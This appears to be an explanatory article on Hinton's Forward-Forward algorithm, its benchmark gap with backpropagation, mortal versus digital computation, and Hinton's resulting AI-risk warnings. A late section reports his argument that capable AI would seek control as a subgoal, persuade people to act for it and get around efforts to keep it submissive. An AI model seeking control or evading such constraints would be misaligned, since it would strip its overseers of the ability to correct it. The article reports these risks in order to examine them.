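Forward-Forward has almost matched backpropagation on a small fully connected network. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) uses a method that compares activities with a prototype for each class. It reports 61.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 62.53% for backpropagation. Both figures are far below what convolutional networks achieve.

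Chen compared backpropagation with a local method on larger networks, using the same layers and training settings for both. Backpropagation was ahead by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than 10. On artificial data, the local method did better relative to backpropagation with more classes, going from 0.2 points behind with 5 classes to 2 points ahead with 50. Tests on artificial data can therefore make local learning look more scalable than it is.

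Chen's method reached only 49.4% on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. Chen also lists a concurrent system from the Forward-Forward family that reached 73.0%, so the low score no longer looks like a limit of local methods in general. A network trained by backpropagation without labels, with only a simple classifier added afterwards, had reached 75.6% in 2020.

Savings in energy and memory have been hard to achieve on ordinary computers. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that the original algorithm took 4 to 13 times as long to train as backpropagation and used 3 to 10 times as much energy. Mono-Forward, a variant by Gong and colleagues with a classifier at each layer and a single forward pass, does better. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), based on about 1,000 runs, found that it used 12.5 to 19.9% less energy than backpropagation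 on the largest networks tested when both methods made the same number of passes through the data. However, Mono-Forward learns more slowly, so it does not yet save energy overall.

Chen measured memory use on a graphics processor with 8 GB. Backpropagation with the images split into smaller batches needed 4.18 GB and processed 157 images per second, while the local method needed 7.90 GB and processed 138. These tests do not cover analog hardware, which was one of Hinton's motives for the algorithm.

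The largest gap so far is in language modelling. In *The Price of Locality* (September 2026), Wu, Liu and Chen trained transformers of five sizes on web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely continuations. The last column shows results for a local method that gives each layer its own classifier.

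| Parameters | Backpropagation | Forward-Forward | Forward-Forward ÷ backpropagation | Local classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 516 | 3.73 | 166 |
| 16 million | 68 | 313 | 4.59 | 84 |
| 30 million | 48 | 275 | 5.74 | 64 |
| 51 million | 39 | 256 | 6.55 | 54 |
| 124 million | 28 | 258 | 9.19 | 42 |

Forward-Forward stopped improving between 51 and 124 million parameters, even though the larger model had a larger training budget. Local classifiers did much better, but they also fell further behind as the models grew, from 1.20 to 1.51 times the perplexity of backpropagation. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results show a trend but don't establish what would happen at the scale of a modern language model.

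### Explaining the gap

Forward-Forward differs from backpropagation in each layer's training objective and in how far errors propagate. Gong and colleagues tested these differences separately on CIFAR-10, using a network with two hidden layers. The original algorithm reached 48.6% accuracy. When they kept its positive and negative examples but let errors propagate through the whole network, accuracy rose only to 50.1%, against 58.4% for standard backpropagation. Comparing the correct label with all the wrong labels at once, instead of one at a time, raised accuracy to 53.3%. Confining errors to individual layers therefore accounted for little of the gap in this shallow network.

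How far errors could travel mattered much more in a deeper network. Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and let errors travel within blocks but not between them. They kept the Forward-Forward objective and changed only the size of the blocks.

| Arrangement | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer (strictly local) | 53.0% |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% |
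| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7% |
| Standard backpropagation | 85.7% |

Loosening locality recovered about 26 of the 33 points between the strictly local network and backpropagation. The remaining 7 points are probably due to the training objective, since they separate two networks in which errors can travel through every layer. Together with the two-layer experiment, this suggests that locality hurts performance more in deeper networks, although the networks differed in other ways too.

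Wu and colleagues propose two reasons for this drawback. One is that while a layer is learning to separate the examples it receives, the layers below are changing their weights, which changes those examples. The team proved that a single layer's loss falls steadily towards its minimum if the other layers stay fixed. For layers that all learn together, they proved only that the average loss comes within some distance of the minimum.

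This guarantee holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values. The distance is also an upper bound, so the proof does not show that the network must get stuck. In a toy model with 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly at first and then slowed at a level that depended on depth, which fits the explanation.

The other proposed reason is that representations collapse. The vectors for different images become more alike with depth, until later layers can barely distinguish them. Backpropagation can counteract this because it sends back different errors for two images that need different corrections at the output. A layer trained locally receives no such signal from the output.

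The collapse theorem assumes that each layer's weights are independent random draws from the same distribution, which is not true of trained weights. The claim that backpropagation preserves diversity also depends on a strong assumption, that errors travel back in nearly the same way for every image.

The experiments support the idea more directly. Wu and colleagues estimated that the error signals in a layer covered an average of 2.2 independent directions in the strictly local network, 8.0 with a single block and 31.7 with backpropagation. When they spread each weight update evenly over all available directions in a smaller network, Forward-Forward's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.7%. That was still 21 points below backpropagation, so a lack of diversity in the updates explains only part of the gap.

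Yousefiramandi's May 2026 study tested a different explanation, which it calls free-riding. In some variants, a later block gets credit for the goodness that earlier blocks have already produced. Suppose the earlier blocks favour the correct label by a margin of 1 and the later block does not yet favour any label. If 70% of the earlier margin counts towards the later block's score, then with the study's settings the later block receives only about 11% of the learning signal it would get on its own.

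Repairing this made the later blocks much better at telling right labels from wrong ones, but barely changed the network's accuracy. In an eight-block network, one repair increased the last block's separation between right and wrong labels 45-fold, from 0.15 to 6.94. Accuracy rose only from 86.79% to 86.84%, measured with an extra classifier trained on the finished network. On CIFAR-100, removing the shared credit increased separation fivefold, while accuracy without the extra classifier fell from 66.8% to 66.4%. The repairs changed individual predictions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

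Network design made a much bigger difference. On a plain convolutional network, Yousefiramandi's version of Forward-Forward reached 29.9% on CIFAR-10, against 90.1% for backpropagation. On a simplified form of the specially designed network, it reached 89.0%. That network already used backpropagation inside its blocks and received the label at every block, so the study does not test the strictly local training that performed badly in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The two sets of results are compatible if later layers need to learn something the earlier layers missed, and training each layer to separate the labels more sharply is not enough to achieve that.

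## 2022 to 2026: mortal computation and the comparison of digital with biological intelligence

Hinton also designed Forward-Forward with hardware in mind. A layer that learns from its own activity needs no information about the rest of the machine, so the algorithm might suit cheap analog chips that nobody could describe exactly. He called computation on such chips mortal. Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023) traces the term to his 2022 paper and defines it as computation inseparable from the physical material that performs it, so that even a system's quirks disappear with its hardware.

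Conventional computing is immortal, because anyone can copy the software, including a neural network's learned weights, to another machine and run it there. If a company destroyed every computer that runs a model, it could load the saved weights onto new ones and have exactly the same model again.

### Giving up copies to save energy

Immortality requires different machines to behave identically, so digital chips must be manufactured precisely and use enough power to keep each transistor clearly on or off. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers in binary the ordinary way takes about 16 × 16 = 256 single-bit operations. An analog circuit can represent one number as a voltage and the other as a conductance, and the resulting current is their product. According to *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), an unofficial summary of a lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, Hinton uses this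 256-fold difference to illustrate the efficiency of biological neurons. The energy saving need not be 256-fold, because a computer does more than multiply.

Ororbia and Friston emphasise the energy used to move data. A conventional computer keeps its weights in memory, and transferring data between memory and processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. A chip that stores each weight in the component that does the multiplication avoids this transfer. They cite a figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A human brain, at about 20 watts, would take more than 7,000 years to use that much energy. However, digital chips can also store weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so they can achieve part of the saving while still allowing the weights to be copied to other hardware.

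Weights learned on one analog chip don't transfer to another because their components vary. Suppose two chips run the same network, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and each component multiplies its setting by an unknown factor. The factors are 1.25 and 1 on chip A, and 0.8 and 0.9 on chip B. For an input of 1 and a target of 5, chip A can learn the settings 2 and 2, because (1.25 × 2) × (1 × 2) = 5. The same settings on chip B produce (0.8 × 2) × (0.9 × 2) = 2.88, so chip B has to learn different ones, such as 2.5 and 2.78.

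Unknown factors also interfere with backpropagation. For example, a hidden unit might feed two outputs through weights set to 2 and 1.8. If the first output is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, backpropagation calculates the hidden unit's error term as 2 × 1 + 1.8 × (−1) = 0.2. But if the hardware actually multiplies those weights by 0.8 and 1.2, the correct value is 1.6 − 2.16 = −0.56, so training moves the hidden unit's incoming weights in the wrong direction. Engineers could measure every component, but that would undo much of the benefit of cheap, imprecise hardware.

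Hinton therefore wanted a learning algorithm that could exploit a chip's analog properties without a good model of them. In Forward-Forward, each layer learns from the activities its own components produce, so the unknown factors in later layers never enter the calculation. An unknown positive factor on one of the layer's own weights changes the size of that weight's step but not its direction. Backpropagation can also tolerate some inaccuracy. Feedback alignment showed this by using random backward weights, but it did badly on ImageNet.

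### Forward-Forward with random magnets

Jaiswal and colleagues adapted Forward-Forward to p-bits, devices whose unstable magnets make them switch randomly between two output values. The probability of the higher value is (1 + tanh V) / 2, where V is the input voltage, so it is 73% at V = 0.5. When p-bits serve as hidden units, each unit is either on or off, so the next layer can add up the weights from the units that are on, without multiplying.

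Forward-Forward also suits analog chips because it avoids converting activities to digital form. These chips can compute a forward pass efficiently, but backpropagation has to store the activities digitally, and the conversion takes up most of the chip's area and power.

Accuracy on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 was close to that of Forward-Forward with ordinary units. Jaiswal and colleagues project that training would use about a tenth of the energy of standard methods, but they ran the networks on conventional graphics processors and calculated the energy use of the proposed hardware from first principles. All the simulated units followed the same formula, so the experiment does not test whether Forward-Forward can learn to use components that differ in unknown ways.

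### A broader meaning of mortality

Ororbia and Friston extend the term beyond hardware. They tie intelligent behaviour to a system's need to stay in existence, so a mortal computer would also have to maintain itself and act on its surroundings to survive. They build on Friston's free energy principle, the theory that living things persist by reducing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. An analog chip plugged into a wall socket could be mortal in Hinton's sense without maintaining itself or acting to survive. Ororbia and Friston suggest that mortal computation may be necessary for artificial general intelligence, but their case is theoretical. Hinton soon came to see mortality mainly as a handicap.

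### "Two Paths to Intelligence"

In late 2022 Hinton was still recommending research into a completely different type of computer. On 25 May 2023 he gave a public lecture in Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence", in which mortal computation served mostly to show what digital computers do better. The abstract, on CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page, contains the whole argument. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the organisers.) It has three premises:

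1. Digital computers can run many copies of exactly the same model. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
2. Analog computers cannot share weights in this way. A younger one has to learn to mimic the outputs of an older one, which is distillation, and Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".
3. Digital computers can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

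Hinton concluded that large digital systems probably acquire knowledge much better than brains do and could soon become much more intelligent than people.

Suppose three copies of a model share a weight of 2 and pool what they learn by averaging their changes to it. The first copy computes a change of +0.03 from its data, and the other two compute −0.01 and +0.04 from theirs. The average is +0.02, so all three copies move to 2.02. If the three batches of data are the same size, one copy would get the same result by processing all of them before updating. Pooling therefore speeds up learning without extracting more from each example.

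The same averaging would make both analog chips give wrong answers, although each gives the correct answer, 5, with its own weights. The average of (2, 2) and (2.5, 2.78) is (2.25, 2.39), which gives an output of 6.72 on chip A and 3.87 on chip B.

### Trillions of bits and a few hundred

Hinton often compares how many bits people and models can exchange. In an interview quoted in Baradar's notes on Hinton, he says that a sentence carries "only a few hundred bits of information at most", while models with a trillion weights share something like a trillion bits each time they average. The summary of the Queen's University lecture gives a lower figure of roughly 100 bits per sentence.

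Even a much smaller model, with a billion 16-bit weights, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, as many as 160 million sentences of 100 bits each. Saying those sentences at five seconds each would take 25 years without a break. If a sentence carries 300 bits, the equivalent is still 53 million sentences.

The number of bits exchanged, however, overstates how much knowledge the copies share. If a copy reads 1,000 sentences of 100 bits each between exchanges, its weight change can contain at most about 100,000 bits of new information about the world, even though sending it takes 16 billion bits. The main benefit is that the copies divide up the reading. With 10,000 copies, each one gains from 10 million sentences in the time it takes to read 1,000. The advantage is therefore closer to the number of copies than to the billionfold difference in bits.

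Hinton used this smaller measure in the abstract for a November 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* He wrote that chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini "can learn thousands of times more than any one person" because thousands of identical agents learn from thousands of datasets.

Distillation can also be faster than human speech. According to the summary of the Queen's University lecture, a digital teacher can give its student about 32,000 probabilities for each next token (piece of text), while a human listener gets only the spoken word, which carries about 6 bits. Analog machines could presumably transmit full sets of probabilities too. They would then be at less of a disadvantage to digital machines than people are, though they still could not merge what they had learned by averaging weights.

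### What changed Hinton's mind

For most of his career, Hinton believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. According to a profile in TIME, he had a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he decided that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already" and was just not yet as large.

In the interview quoted by Baradar, Hinton attributes the change to his research at Google. He had been trying to design analog language models that would use much less power, and "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital". He says the difference in how fast people and models can share information "got me scared". In late 2023, he said on *The New Yorker Radio Hour* that digital models' ability to pass knowledge to one another had made him feel he needed to speak publicly about the threat.

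The performance of chatbots also contributed to Hinton's alarm. Fortune (2024), citing WIRED, traces it to a chatbot that correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny. At a conference in May 2023, he said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much as a person (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

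These accounts are compatible. The joke could have persuaded him that digital networks understood language, while the analog project gave him a reason to expect them to overtake people. In the two interviews where he explains the change himself, he emphasizes sharing knowledge.

It is less clear that the argument made him leave Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned to share his concerns, and TIME reported that he wanted to speak freely. Brown's report mentions both his age, 75, and his change of mind. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said he had left at the end of April 2023 "because I was old", and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. By his own account, he might have retired around that time anyway, but he would have had much less to warn about if he had not changed his mind.

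### From faster learning to loss of control

Learning faster than people does not by itself give a machine a reason to harm them, and Hinton made a separate argument for why it might do so on *The New Yorker Radio Hour*. An effective AI system has to create subgoals, just as someone who wants to fly home first has to get to an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would probably seek it. If such a system were much more intelligent than people, it could persuade them to do whatever it could not do directly.

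In 2023 Hinton had no solution. By August 2025 he was proposing at a conference that companies give AI models "maternal instincts", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Egan reported for CNN that he also rejected the idea of keeping AI systems submissive. "That's not going to work," he said, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around it. In the Queen's University lecture in January 2026, he gave the example of a baby, who can control its more intelligent mother because evolution has made her care about it. The lecture also repeated the comparison between mortal and immortal computation, now with 10,000 copies of a model pooling their weight changes.

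Another route to superintelligence has since become more prominent in his warnings. On 28 September 2026, Hinton and others, including Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on whether automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence preliminary and list computing power, data and training time as possible bottlenecks. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview from 6 October, describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which AI helps to develop better AI. Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) reports that Hinton told Channel 4 News in November that AI was close to being able to improve itself in this way.

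His estimates of the danger vary. He has often put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) that he was not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Eight days after that interview appeared, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. In November he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of extermination. None of these estimates follows from the argument about digital learning, which concerns AI systems' abilities and not their goals.

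### Do copies make up for inefficient learning?

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár raised two objections to the argument in May 2023. One was that having many copies of a digital model helps little if each copy learns little from an interaction. If a person learned 10,000 times as much from each interaction as one copy did, 10,000 copies would together learn only as much as that person.

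There is reason to think the brain does learn more from each experience. As Hinton noted when he proposed GLOM, a child's visual system has far more synapses than fixations to train them on, so it has to learn a lot from little experience. Language models have the opposite problem of fitting enormous amounts of text into comparatively few weights. A learning procedure that suits one of these situations can do badly in the other.

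How much this matters depends on how quickly the data arrive. Copies can divide up existing text and read it in parallel, so inefficient learning requires more computing power but not much more time. Copies are less useful when the data arrive slowly. If researchers need to know how one patient responds to a drug over five years, for example, the study will still take five years even with a thousand copies.

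The advantage also depends on the copies actually pooling what they learn. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in May 2023, according to Brown. That describes copies during training. The chatbots of the time did not change their weights while talking to users, so the other copies learned nothing from a conversation unless the company later trained on it.

Progress since then has made the objection less important in practice. Huxiu describes how Hinton recently discussed with GPT an idea about the wake-sleep algorithm, a method from the 1990s that trains one network to recognise data and another to generate them. The model found a problem in his idea and suggested an experiment. It ran the experiment on a small dataset, then on a larger one, and returned the new results within minutes. Hinton used to wait about a week for a student to do this. He still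 chose the problem and judged what the results meant. The episode shows that digital models can become useful researchers even if they learned inefficiently, but it does not show whether they now learn more from each example.

### Could a better analog algorithm be found?

Huszár also objected that failure to find a good learning procedure for analog hardware does not show that none exists. The brain is strong evidence that one does, since it learns with analog components and very little power. Hinton's third premise is about the procedures "yet found", so it describes the state of research rather than a permanent limit.

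In research since 2023, local learning methods have continued to lag behind backpropagation, most clearly in language modelling. But nearly all of the experiments ran on digital computers, so they do not show how much a local method might gain from hardware built for it. Hinton's return to the wake-sleep algorithm, which in its original form also did not use backpropagation, suggests that he is still looking for alternatives.

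Even with a very good analog algorithm, the first two premises would still hold. Analog machines still could not average their weights, and a digital computer could simulate the new algorithm and run it on thousands of identical copies. The simulation would use more energy, so analog hardware could compete by being cheaper. If it were cheap enough, many more mortal machines might together learn as much as the digital copies, but each machine would still have to acquire the others' knowledge by distillation.
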